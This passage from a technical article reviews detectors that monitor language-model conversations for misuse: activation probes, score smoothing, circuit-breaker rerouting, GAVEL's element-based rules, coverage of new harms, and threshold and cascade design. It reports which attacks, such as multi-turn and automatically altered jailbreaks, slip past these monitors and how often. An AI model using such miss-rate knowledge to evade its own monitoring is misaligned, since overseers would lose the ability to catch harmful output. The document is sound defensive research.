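| Mean linear probe | 11.41% | 8.20% |
| Attention probe | 10.07% | 3.28% |
| Linear probe with EMA | 16.78% | 75.41% |
| MultiMax, trained as an attention probe | 17.45% | 70.49% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 6.71% | 11.48% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 7.04% | 4.92% |

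The paper does not give the size of these two sets, but every percentage in the table except the 7.04% fits 149 short requests and 61 conversations. If those are the sizes, the selected probe flagged 10 short requests and the mean linear probe flagged 17, which could easily be chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the larger differences between probes on the conversations, where the MultiMax probe flagged 43 of 61 and the selected probe flagged 7.

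The longer a conversation about security, the more likely it is to contain a token that triggers a detector, even if the user is a defender. But the rules that reacted to single tokens also caught more of the real attacks spread over several turns. The selected probe wrongly flags fewer security professionals, but it missed 26.25% of these attacks, compared with 2.70% for the MultiMax probe.

### Judging a reply while the model writes it

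Kramár and colleagues' probes score only the user's input. A detector that monitors the model's reply has to update its score at every new token, which takes little compute under any of these rules. With attention, each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones, but Kramár and colleagues show that a running update gives the same result as recomputing the average. If A is the weighted average so far, v is the new token's value and β is the new token's share of the total weight, the new average is A + β(v − A). The detector needs to store only the average and the total weight for each head.

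Labels that cover whole exchanges make a reply detector harder to train. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph, but only one then turns to weapons. Ordinary training treats the shared paragraph as harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, which pushes its score towards 0.5. The detector would then be close to flagging harmless text.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed the training in two ways to prevent this. One change is called logit smoothing, a logit being the total before the sigmoid. They replace the total zₜ at each token with the average over the last M tokens:

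z̄ₜ = (1/M) Σₖ zₜ₋ₖ, for k from 0 to M − 1

The researchers average the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens (M = 16). If one token scores +10 and the 15 before it score −2, the average is −1.25 and the detector raises no flag. A passage that scores high throughout still produces a high average. Once the probe is in use, the researchers switch to an exponential moving average because it requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores. How well this suppresses a single spike depends on how quickly older scores fade. In the earlier example, with α = 0.5, older scores faded too quickly to stop a stray score of +5 from raising a flag.

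The other change concerns the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. At each token, the basic penalty is the binary cross-entropy (BCE), which is small when the probe gives the correct label a high probability and large when it is confidently wrong. Instead of averaging these penalties equally, the researchers weight them by the probe's own scores:

loss = Σₜ ωₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where ωₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(z̄ᵤ/τ)

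Here y is the label of the whole exchange, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and the sum over u covers every position included in the loss. The setting τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight.

For an exchange with smoothed scores of −3, −3 and +3 at three positions, the penalties are 3.05, 3.05 and 0.05 if it is harmful, and 0.05, 0.05 and 3.05 if it is harmless.

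| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe was correct to give low scores until the harm appeared. Equal weights still penalise it heavily for the two low scores at the start, while softmax weights barely penalise it. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and softmax weights make it account for almost the entire loss. The difference between the weightings grows with length. In a 1,000-token reply, equal weights would give one confident false alarm only a thousandth of the total weight, even though a single flag is enough to cut off the reply.

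The researchers tested the changes on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get dangerous information out of Claude. They set each detector to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The probe with neither change missed the largest number of harmful replies. Each change alone reduced the misses, and both together reduced them the most. A fix for false positives can also reduce false negatives because fewer stray spikes on ordinary conversations allow a developer to lower the threshold and still flag only 0.1% of those conversations.

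Windows of around 16 tokens gave the best results, and much longer ones did worse, as expected from dilution. The researchers also tried training on the highest score reached so far, which resembles how a reply detector works in use, but this performed worse. They note that this loss adjusts the probe only at the highest-scoring token, which can make training difficult.

Reading more layers also helped. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector and trained a single linear probe on it. About 1.4% of the attacks then succeeded, and probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse. Kramár and colleagues read only one layer and did not test using more. Activations from every layer take up far more storage, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues recomputed them during training instead of saving them. They also cut the test exchanges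 to 20,000 tokens, so they did not test how an all-layer probe handles prompts as long as those in the Gemini study.

The all-layer probe missed fewer attacks than the smaller of two text classifiers and almost as few as the larger one, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, by an amount the paper does not report. All three detectors flagged 0.1% of WildChat, where few people ask about laboratory work, so comparing them on ordinary chat would not have shown this difference. A developer choosing between a probe and a text classifier for a service that scientists use would also need to match how often the two flag harmless scientific requests.

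### Training the model to derail harmful replies

Every detector described so far leaves the model unchanged. Another approach changes the model so that its output becomes incoherent when it begins to produce something harmful. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called representation rerouting.

They began with two sets of text. One contained harmful requests and replies, and the other contained material that the model should continue to handle normally, such as everyday instructions. They then trained small add-on weights while keeping a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. If h is an activation in the original model and h′ is the activation at the same place in the modified one, the two losses are:

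rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′)), for harmful text

retain loss = ‖h − h′‖, for text to preserve

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the rerouting loss pushes activations for harmful text until they are at right angles to their original direction. The retain loss keeps activations for other text close to their original values. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and shifts gradually until both losses have equal weight. For two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, training took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

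A model modified this way produces no harm score, so the developer has no threshold to adjust after training. If the model blocks too much, the developer has to change the training text or the balance of the losses and train again. The researchers suggest adding a probe that detects rerouting, so that the service can stop the reply and explain why. The probe would have a threshold, but adjusting it would change only when the service stops a reply, not when the model reroutes.

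Rerouting also changes what a false positive looks like. A user whose harmless request triggers it may get a refusal or incoherent text, and may not be able to tell a block from a malfunction. The developer has no log of flags to review. To count these errors, Zou and colleagues ran 500 harmless WildChat requests through each model and searched the replies for refusal phrases. For the rerouted models, they also looked for garbled replies using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. Errors rose from 10 requests (2.0%) to 17 (3.4%) for Mistral and from 11 (2.2%) to 31 (6.2%) for Llama-3.

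Rerouting was compared with probes trained on the same text, with the probes' thresholds adjusted so that errors on WildChat were about equal. A probe stopped the reply if its score on any token crossed the threshold. The last column gives results for undisguised harmful requests.

| Model | Safeguard | Harmless requests refused | Plain harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None added | 2.0% | 57.8% |
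| Mistral 7B | Linear probe | 3.6% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Neural-network probe | 3.6% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Rerouting | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | None added | 2.2% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | Linear probe | 6.2% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | Neural-network probe | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | Rerouting | 6.2% | 1.2% |

Rerouting did better than the probes on both models and, on average, against requests designed to get past safeguards. But the probes were simple by later standards. Each read a single layer, and a single token could trigger it, a weakness that smoothing and rolling means address. The comparison therefore does not show that rerouting would beat the newer probes.

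WildChat also provides little evidence about the effect on specialists. XSTest, the public collection of harmless requests with alarming words, isn't a fair test of the rerouted models because it was included in the retain set. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025), which tests a different method that alters activations specifically to reduce mistaken refusals, suggests that errors on such requests can be much more common than on ordinary chat. One of the three treated models still refused 6.8% of requests in one set of harmless but suspicious-looking questions, and about 28% in each of two other sets. These figures don't measure rerouting, but they make its rates of 3.4% and 6.2% on everyday requests a poor guide to how it would treat a toxicologist.

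A developer can also alter activations only when a detector flags the request. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested this on several models, including RWKV-6 and Zamba2, which each received 100 harmless but provocative requests. The detector flagged none of these requests, so both models ran unmodified and refused at the same rates with or without the safeguard, 32.0% for RWKV-6 and 3.0% for Zamba2. With this design, the developer can still adjust the detector's threshold, but the safeguard alters the model's activations on every harmless request that the detector wrongly flags. Zero flags in 100 requests is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 3%.

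## Covering the known forms of harm

A detector's developer must decide which forms of harm it should look for. They can supply labelled examples for it to learn from, or write explicit rules. Either way, the detector is most reliable on the forms of harm that the examples or rules cover. A probe trained only on requests for malware may miss a script for a romance scam, however well it combines its scores for individual tokens.

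### How coverage limits detection

Coverage is the share of harmful requests whose form the developer built or trained the detector to recognise. If c is the coverage, r the detection rate on covered forms and r₀ the detection rate on all other forms, then:

share caught = c·r + (1 − c)·r₀

Suppose that a detector catches 95% of covered requests and 10% of the rest.

| Coverage | Caught from covered forms | Caught from other forms | Total caught |
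|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85.5% | 1.0% | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 28.5% | 7.0% | 35.5% |

The detector is the same in both rows, but coverage falls when people find new ways to misuse the model. A developer whose test set contains only covered forms will measure a detection rate of 95% in both cases.

The value of r₀ depends on how closely a new form resembles the old ones. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested a text classifier on four risk topics left out of its training data. On three of them, it did about as well as a version trained on every topic, but on the fourth, copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2%. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) held out whole types of jailbreak. Its classifier still had a very high AUROC, but the false negative rate at its threshold rose to 8%.

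Detectors can also perform poorly on categories that are named in a written policy. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several text classifiers against the rules of real platforms and scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of harmful items caught. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. A single value of r can therefore hide large differences between categories.

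### Building rules from cognitive elements

In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) propose writing explicit rules over a model's activations, much as computer security teams share rules for spotting intrusions. They first break harmful behaviour into smaller parts called cognitive elements. Their 23 elements include instructions to the user, such as to click a link or send money, and tasks, such as creating content. Others are behaviours, such as making threats or posing as a human, and topics, such as taxation.

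The researchers teach a detector each element with about 300 short texts that express it, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" for threats. They ask the model to think about the element while revising each text, and record its activations as it writes the revision. The detector identified elements more accurately this way than when the model only read the texts. The activations come from the output of attention in a block of middle and later layers. GAVEL caught an average of 95.5% of harmful conversations with these activations, compared with 82.3% with activations from the small neural network in each layer.

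A small recurrent network then reads the activations in segments of five tokens and gives each element its own probability. Several elements can be present at once, even though each training text represents only one. In the tests, 54% of the harmful conversations that GAVEL detected contained tokens with more than one active element.

The rules combine elements with AND, OR and NOT. These are four of the nine in the study:

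| Target | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tax scam | Threaten AND taxation |
| Phishing | Create content AND (tell the user to click OR tell the user to provide something OR personal information) |
| Racist content | Create content AND ethnic or racial identity AND (threaten OR hate speech) |
| Election propaganda | Create content AND electoral politics |

GAVEL checks the rules over a window of the N most recent tokens. An element counts as present if its probability crossed its threshold anywhere in that window, and a rule fires as soon as the elements present satisfy it. Suppose a conversation mentions taxes at token 40 and contains a threat at token 400. With a window of 100 tokens, the tax-scam rule does not fire, because the two elements are never in the window together. If the window covers the whole conversation, the rule fires at token 400.

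Rozenfeld and colleagues usually let the window cover the whole conversation, which helps catch scams that develop slowly. But an element then counts as present for the rest of the conversation once it appears, so unrelated passages in a long conversation can together satisfy a rule. Someone who asks for help with a tax return and later asks for a villain's threatening speech could trigger the tax-scam rule. The risk of a false positive grows with length, as it does for a detector that takes the maximum token score.

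A developer who wants an adjustable threshold for the whole rule can use a score instead of a yes-or-no result. For a rule that requires k elements with probabilities P₁ to Pₖ, the score is their geometric mean:

score = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ)^(1/k)

If taxation has a probability of 0.9 and threaten has 0.1, the score is their geometric mean, 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. The geometric mean stays low when any required element is missing, which matches the AND in the rule.

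Developers have to compromise on how broad to make the elements. Very narrow elements would require a long list of rules to cover every variant of hate speech, but rules built from very broad ones would flag harmless conversations on the same topic. Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend starting from one specific misuse, such as automating a financial scam by phone, rather than a category as broad as "all phone scams". The developer then picks a few elements that describe that misuse and writes the rule.

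The election rule shows how hard this is. Read literally, it covers any article about an election, including a neutral one. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the definitions behind the rules and asked it to judge the text of conversations, it caught 85% of the harmful election conversations but also flagged 30% of the harmless ones. Without the definitions, it flagged none of the harmless ones but caught only 66% of the harmful ones. GAVEL flagged 1% of the same harmless conversations, which suggests that its detector had learned something narrower than the names of the elements imply. That helped here, but it also means that a reader can't tell from a rule's wording exactly what the rule will flag.

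*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a related problem in detectors that receive a rule as text. One detector correctly flagged a company for keeping data for 400 days when the rule allowed 90, but it also flagged the company when the researchers deleted the rule or replaced it with an unrelated one. These changes left accuracy the same for every rule-reading text classifier they tested and for an activation probe of their own. In GAVEL, ordinary code applies the rule after the network has scored the elements, so changing the rule changes what gets flagged. Developers whose detector reads the rule as text can check for this problem by deleting the rule and testing again.

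### How well GAVEL's rules worked

For each of nine kinds of misuse, Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 150 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. They set aside 50 of the harmful conversations to choose thresholds. In the main comparison, which used the open model Mistral 7B, their detector, GAVEL, flagged 0% to 2% of the harmless conversations in each category. In a separate comparison with GPT-4, GAVEL missed 0% to 14% of the harmful ones. GPT-4, which read only the text, did about as well on these plainly worded conversations.

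The researchers also trained an activation classifier on whole categories of misuse instead of elements. It flagged an average of 7% of the closely related harmless conversations, and 35% of those about phishing. The result was reversed when the researchers ran both detectors on ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of chats in which people ask an assistant for information or writing.

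| Detector | Harmless phishing lookalikes flagged | Average across nine sets of lookalikes | UltraChat conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on whole categories | 35% | 7% | 3% |
| GAVEL | 0% | Under 1% | 8.8% |

Most services receive far more ordinary conversations than hard negatives, so GAVEL could produce more false positives overall despite its better results on hard negatives. One likely reason it flags ordinary conversations is that elements such as "create content" are common in them. GAVEL flagged only 0.8% of a sample of everyday dialogues from another collection, in which people rarely ask for writing.

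The false positive rates also vary within the paper. GAVEL's rule for online-shopping scams flagged 0% of the related harmless conversations in the main comparison, 4% in the comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in the comparison of activation sources. The experiments may have used different thresholds or samples. A rate of 14% would be unacceptable in most services, so a developer would have to measure the rule's false positive rate again on their own traffic.

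Another weakness is that GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations. Harmful conversations may be easier to detect when their style matches the training data, and real scammers may write differently. The results did hold in Spanish and Mandarin. Rozenfeld and colleagues trained the elements on English texts, but when they tested four of the rules in those two languages, GAVEL caught 86% to 98% of harmful conversations and flagged at most 2% of harmless ones.

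The researchers also built a tool in which language models write new elements and rules from a description of the misuse. They tested the resulting rules on public datasets they had not used during development. The rules caught 76% of phishing requests, 97% of politically risky content, 91% of racist content and 98% of homophobic content. The researchers report no false positive rates for these tests, and a rule that flagged everything would catch 100%, so the figures show little about whether the rules are usable.

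A more informative test covered deceptive medical marketing, in which a model secretly promotes a medical service while appearing to give neutral advice. The new rule caught 72.8% of 250 harmful conversations and flagged 1 of 100 harmless ones, while GPT-4 caught 24.4% and flagged no harmless ones. Because the test included so few harmless conversations, GAVEL's actual false positive rate could be as high as about 5%.

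Developers can update GAVEL without retraining the detector only if the new rule recombines existing elements. The medical rule needed elements for healthcare, deception and promotion, none of which were among the original 23, so the network had to learn them before the rule could use them. Collecting 300 short texts is still much less work than collecting hundreds of full conversations for every new kind of misuse.

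### How false positives add up across rules

Adding rules increases coverage, but each one can also flag harmless traffic. Suppose a developer has 20 rules and each flags 0.01% of harmless exchanges. If no harmless exchange triggers more than one rule, together they flag 20 × 0.01% = 0.2%. If all 20 rules flag exactly the same exchanges, the total stays at 0.01%. In general:

highest rate of any single rule ≤ combined rate ≤ sum of all the rates

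On a service with a million harmless exchanges a day, the 20 rules would wrongly flag between 100 and 2,000 of them. The total is likely to be near the upper end because rules for unrelated harms tend to wrongly flag different people. For example, a phishing rule may flag a marketing team, and a rule about racist content may flag a history teacher.

Testing each rule separately can hide how false positives add up across rules. GAVEL's tests used 500 harmless conversations for each category, and a rule that flags none of 500 could still flag about 0.6% of harmless traffic. Twenty such rules could together flag up to 12%. To keep the combined rate at or below 0.2%, a developer would have to show that each rule flags no more than 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 harmless exchanges with no flags. It is easier to run all the rules together on one large sample of ordinary traffic and count the exchanges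 that any of them flags. The developer can then see which rules cause the most false positives and decide whether those rules catch enough harm to justify keeping them.

### Broad categories, narrow rules and outlier detection

Narrow rules tend to have a low r₀, the catch rate for harmful requests of forms the detector doesn't cover, because a request that doesn't match any rule goes through. A classifier trained on a broad category may catch some new forms because they share a topic or tone with old ones, but it will also flag more harmless requests with that topic or tone. Which one catches more harm depends on coverage, the share of harmful requests that take a covered form. If narrow rules catch 95% of covered requests and 2% of others, while a broad classifier catches 85% and 40%, the narrow rules catch more harm only when coverage is above about 79%.

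| Coverage | Narrow rules catch | Broad classifier catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| 0.3 | 29.9% | 53.5% |

With these invented rates, the narrow rules catch more harm than the broad classifier only when their coverage is above about 79%. Narrow rules are therefore better suited to a well-understood misuse such as tax scams. A broad classifier is better where new forms of harm appear often, if users can tolerate its false positives.

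An outlier detector needs no examples of harm, because the developer trains it on harmless traffic and it flags whatever looks unusual. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes how to set the threshold. The developer scores a sample of harmless requests and, for a target false positive rate of 1%, sets the threshold so that 99% of them score below it.

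The 1% applies only while harmless traffic resembles that sample. For models that read both images and text, *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) found that an outlier detector's precision dropped sharply when harmless inputs came from unfamiliar fields, such as questions about medical images. A service that gained many doctors as customers could have the same problem. The problem may depend on the method, because *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested another detector on harmless questions about art, computer science and mathematics and found normal scores.

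Outlier detection also misses new harms phrased in ordinary wording. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) introduced a text classifier that retrains itself when it detects requests unlike its training data. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six new threats. The classifier never reacted to two of them, misinformation about territorial disputes and misinformation that could cause physical harm, because their wording looked ordinary. Its final F1 on the territorial misinformation was 0.19.

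Ming and colleagues use outlier detection differently, to update a text classifier sold by Sangfor, a security company that employs some of them. Their system compares the meaning of each conversation with the training data and groups the unusual ones. When a group reaches 30 conversations, a person decides whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in what users ask about, or noise. The system flags unusual conversations for review instead of blocking them, so it doesn't penalize harmless users for working in an unfamiliar field.

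### Updating after a new form of harm appears

An update in Ming and colleagues' system starts when Sangfor's security team confirms a new threat and supplies at least 30 examples. Language models expand these into about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new category such as help with illegal gambling, the harmless half is all hard negatives, like requests for advice on avoiding gambling. The current classifier then runs on each example eight times. The system keeps every example with a wrong or uncertain result, along with some of the easier ones. It trains a new classifier on these and all the examples kept from earlier updates.

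A new version normally goes into service only if its F1 is at least 0.95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 0.05 on any earlier one. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the old manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception involved a language with little training data.

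| New threat | Version | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | Original | 42.58% | 17.79% |
| Help with gambling | Updated | 98.88% | 1.50% |
| Requests framed as role-play | Original | 97.38% | 66.87% |
| Requests framed as role-play | Updated | 97.70% | 1.71% |

The original classifier caught nearly all the harmful role-play, but only because it flagged most role-play of any kind. An unfamiliar form can therefore lead to false positives instead of misses, which the coverage formula leaves out. This makes harmless examples as important to the update as harmful ones. The choice of examples also matters. When the researchers trained on only the gambling examples that were difficult for the old classifier, the new one flagged 8.77% of harmless requests instead of 1.50%.

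This system updates a text classifier with 1.7 billion parameters. A probe has far fewer weights, so retraining it takes much less computation, and the harder problem is finding enough examples of a new harm. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied probes trained on 1 to 10 examples of the target behaviour. They used spam emails from the Enron-Spam collection and dishonest answers from the MASK benchmark, so their results may not carry over to harmful requests.

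For each small set of positive examples, they compared training on an equal number of negative examples with training on many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). They weighted the loss for their linear probes so that the many negatives would not outweigh the few positives. The table gives the average gain from using many negatives, for the five types of probe with the highest AUROC. Detection rates are at a false positive rate of 1%, and the gains are in percentage points.

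| Test | Positive examples | Gain in AUROC | Gain in detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron-Spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 9.3 |
| Enron-Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| MASK | 1–10 | 0.055 | 3.4 |
| MASK | 50–150 | 0.007 | 4.1 |
| Spam text messages, after training on email | 1–10 | 0.012 | −3.1 |

Harmless traffic is plentiful, so a developer can easily use many negative examples. But the benefit did not clearly transfer from email to text messages, where the detection rate fell slightly. A probe updated this way may work well on the form of harm in its examples and gain nothing on a related one.

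Tyagi and Heimersheim also used a language model to write extra spam emails. Doubling the positive examples this way raised the detection rate by about 10 percentage points, roughly as much as doubling the real ones. Increasing them tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse on average, possibly because the probes learned the style of the generated emails, some of which were very similar. Ming and colleagues expanded their examples far more without this problem, but they used several language models, checked each example and rejected bad ones.

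*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) had also found large gains from generated examples. The researchers took one successful example of each of six ways of getting past safeguards, had a language model write up to 1,000 variations on each, and retrained a text classifier on the results. The success rate of new attempts fell more than 240-fold for the same strategies and more than 15-fold for altered versions. Across both groups, about 12% of attempts still succeeded without the generated variations, and about 1.3% with them. The researchers adjusted the threshold to keep the refusal rate on ordinary requests about the same, so the improvement did not come from simply blocking more requests.

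Some developers avoid retraining the whole detector. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), each threat has its own classifier, and developers train another for each new threat without changing the existing ones. This keeps updates from weakening detection of older harms, but if every classifier checks every request, their false positives add up as they do for rules. *LiSA* (2026) keeps the original detector fixed and turns occasional user reports into reusable guidance for it. With *Persona Guardrail* (2026), developers mainly edit a readable list of permitted and prohibited purposes. They test each change on examples that were not used to write it. They never split variants of the same attack between these test examples and the ones used to write the change, because testing on near-copies would make the change look better than it is.

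The value of a fast update depends on how much harm occurs before it arrives. Suppose people send 50 requests a day in a new form and the detector misses 90% of them. Then 45 requests get through if the update takes one day, and 630 if it takes two weeks. The days before anyone notices the new form add to both totals. Peng and colleagues conclude that rapid updating is best suited to misuse that requires many exchanges or does limited harm each time, such as running a scam. If a single answer could cause a disaster, the detector has to catch the first request, before the developer has any examples of its form.

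## Setting the threshold and handling flagged exchanges

A developer who wants to catch a new form of harm on the first request can lower the threshold, but the detector will then flag more harmless exchanges. When harm is rare, even a small rise in the false positive rate can add thousands of wrongly flagged exchanges. A wrongly flagged user who gets a slightly weaker answer loses much less than one who gets no answer.

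### Why most flags fall on harmless exchanges

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of which are harmful. Its detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 0.05%. It flags 90 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 90 / 5,090, or about 1.8%.

| False positive rate | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
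|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.38% | 90 | 38,000 | 0.24% |

The number of harmful exchanges and the 90% are invented, but the two rates match figures that Anthropic has published for different versions of its safeguards. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could flag only about one in 111,000 harmless exchanges.

The calculation is easier to follow in odds, which compare the number of harmful exchanges with the number of harmless ones:

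odds that a flagged exchange is harmful = odds before the flag × (detection rate / false positive rate)

Before a flag, the odds that an exchange is harmful are 100 to 9,999,900, or about 1 to 100,000. A flag multiplies those odds by 0.90 / 0.0005 = 1,800, raising them to 0.018. This is strong evidence of harm, but the starting odds are so low that the exchange is still probably harmless. Halving the false positive rate would raise precision from 1.8% to 3.5%, while catching all 100 harmful exchanges instead of 90 would raise it only to 2.0%.

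### When a flag is worth its cost

Low precision can be acceptable if a missed exchange would do far more damage than a wrongly flagged one. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive, and passing it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a false negative. Flagging is the cheaper choice when:

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative

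If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong flag, the detector should flag any exchange with a probability of harm above about 0.1%. Of the 1,000 identical requests about a toxin, 10 are harmful and 990 are not, which gives the same break-even ratio of 99 as before.

The rule applies to exchanges right at the threshold, so averages over all flags can mislead. Suppose a developer considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, and lowering the threshold raises the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.38% while catching 95 harmful exchanges instead of 90. The change adds 33,000 false positives to catch 5 more harmful exchanges, or 6,600 for each one, so lowering the threshold is a mistake by the developer's own standard. Averaged over all flags, there are only 400 false positives for each harmful exchange caught, which is within the developer's limit of 1,000.

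The rule also needs a real probability, and a probe's score usually isn't one. Training sets contain far more harm than live traffic does. In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on a set in which about 62% of the examples were attacks. Suppose that a probe's scores are accurate probabilities on a training set that is half harmful. To convert a score s to live traffic, the developer multiplies its odds by the odds of harm in that traffic:

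p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × base rate / (1 − base rate)

If 1 in 100,000 exchanges is harmful, a score of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 × 0.00001, or a probability of about 0.1%, that the exchange is harmful. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold should be near 0.99, far above the usual 0.5. This calculation holds only if live harmful and harmless exchanges resemble those in the training set, and they often don't.

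Developers rarely know the base rate of harmful conversations or how bad a false positive or a false negative would be. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead set several of their detectors to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Choosing a limit like this still means weighing the two errors, because the developer has decided that catching more harm would not justify flagging more conversations.

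### What the Gemini study's error weights imply

Kramár and colleagues stated their priorities as numbers. For each probe, they chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of its error rates on validation data:

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ·errorᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The weight w was 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic unrelated to security, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. The researchers chose these weights because attacks are very rare, they wanted to almost never flag ordinary requests, and they considered it acceptable to flag some hard negatives.

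These weights multiply error rates, and one percentage point of ordinary traffic contains far more exchanges than one percentage point of attacks. The tenfold weight on false positives therefore does not mean that each one counts as ten times worse than a missed attack. The table applies the weights to an invented mix of 10 million exchanges. The last column shows the weight per exchange, scaled so that the value for ordinary traffic is 1.

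| Kind of exchange | Number | Weight | Implied cost of one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and harmless | 9,900,000 | 50 | 1 |
| Harmless but about security | 99,900 | 2 | 4 |
| Attack | 100 | 5 | 9,900 |

With this mix, the weights make one missed attack about 9,900 times as bad as one wrongly flagged ordinary exchange. If attacks were ten times as common, the same weights would make it about 990 times as bad. A developer who copies the weights to a service with a different base rate of attacks therefore changes how much a missed attack counts relative to a false positive.

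The weights also affect who gets blocked. The selected probe wrongly flags 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.71% of short hard negatives. At those rates, the example service would wrongly flag about 69,300 ordinary exchanges and 6,700 security exchanges. Security work is 1% of the traffic but would receive about 9% of the false positives.

The researchers' validation data contained no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 did not affect the threshold and could not reduce false positives for these users. It affected only the overall test error, which the researchers used to compare finished detectors. A developer who wants to limit false positives among security professionals has to include their requests in the data used to set the threshold.

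In an earlier version of the study, the researchers gave missed attacks a weight of 1. They changed it to 5 because the resulting detectors missed too many attacks. For the selected design, the maximum of rolling means, the results were:

| Error | Missed attacks weighted 5 | Missed attacks weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
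| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Attacks altered by an automated system missed | 42.46% | 69.61% |

The lower weight reduces every kind of false positive in the table by more than two thirds but nearly doubles the share of short attacks missed. On the example service, it would wrongly flag about 48,500 fewer ordinary exchanges and miss 8 more attacks, or roughly 6,000 fewer false positives for each extra miss. That trade is worth making at a weight of 1, where a missed attack counts for about 1,980 ordinary false positives, but not at a weight of 5, where it counts for about 9,900. The right weight cannot be determined from the measurements.

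### Sending doubtful cases to a language model

Even at 0.21%, the probe would wrongly flag more than 20,000 ordinary exchanges in 10 million. A developer can reduce such errors by getting a second opinion on doubtful cases. A cascade does this by running a cheap detector on everything and a costlier one on a small share. The cascade in the Gemini study has two thresholds and works as follows:

1. The probe scores the request.
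2. If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the request passes.
3. If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the cascade flags the request.
4. If the score falls between the two, a separate language model reads the request and decides.

To choose the two thresholds, the developer starts by assuming that every request goes to the language model, then hands requests back to the probe, working inward from the lowest and highest scores. Each step hands back the group that adds the least error for each language-model call saved. Sometimes this reduces the error, because the probe is right about a request that the language model misjudges. The two thresholds need not be equally far from the middle. If false positives on ordinary traffic carry a heavy weight, it may be worth having the language model check more of the requests that the probe would flag.

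Kramár and colleagues' selected probe had a weighted test error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cascade that ran the probe first and sent about 8% of cases to Flash had a lower error than either alone. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier, so almost all of the cascade's cost comes from the calls to Flash.

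The paper's cost and usage figures do not quite match. It reports that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. If every call cost the same, sending 8% of cases to Flash would cost about one twelfth as much as sending all of them. An appendix gives the share as about 3% for what appears to be the same setting, which would bring the cost closer to one thirtieth. The one-fiftieth figure may describe a narrower band that still beats Flash, or the cases sent to Flash may have been shorter than average.

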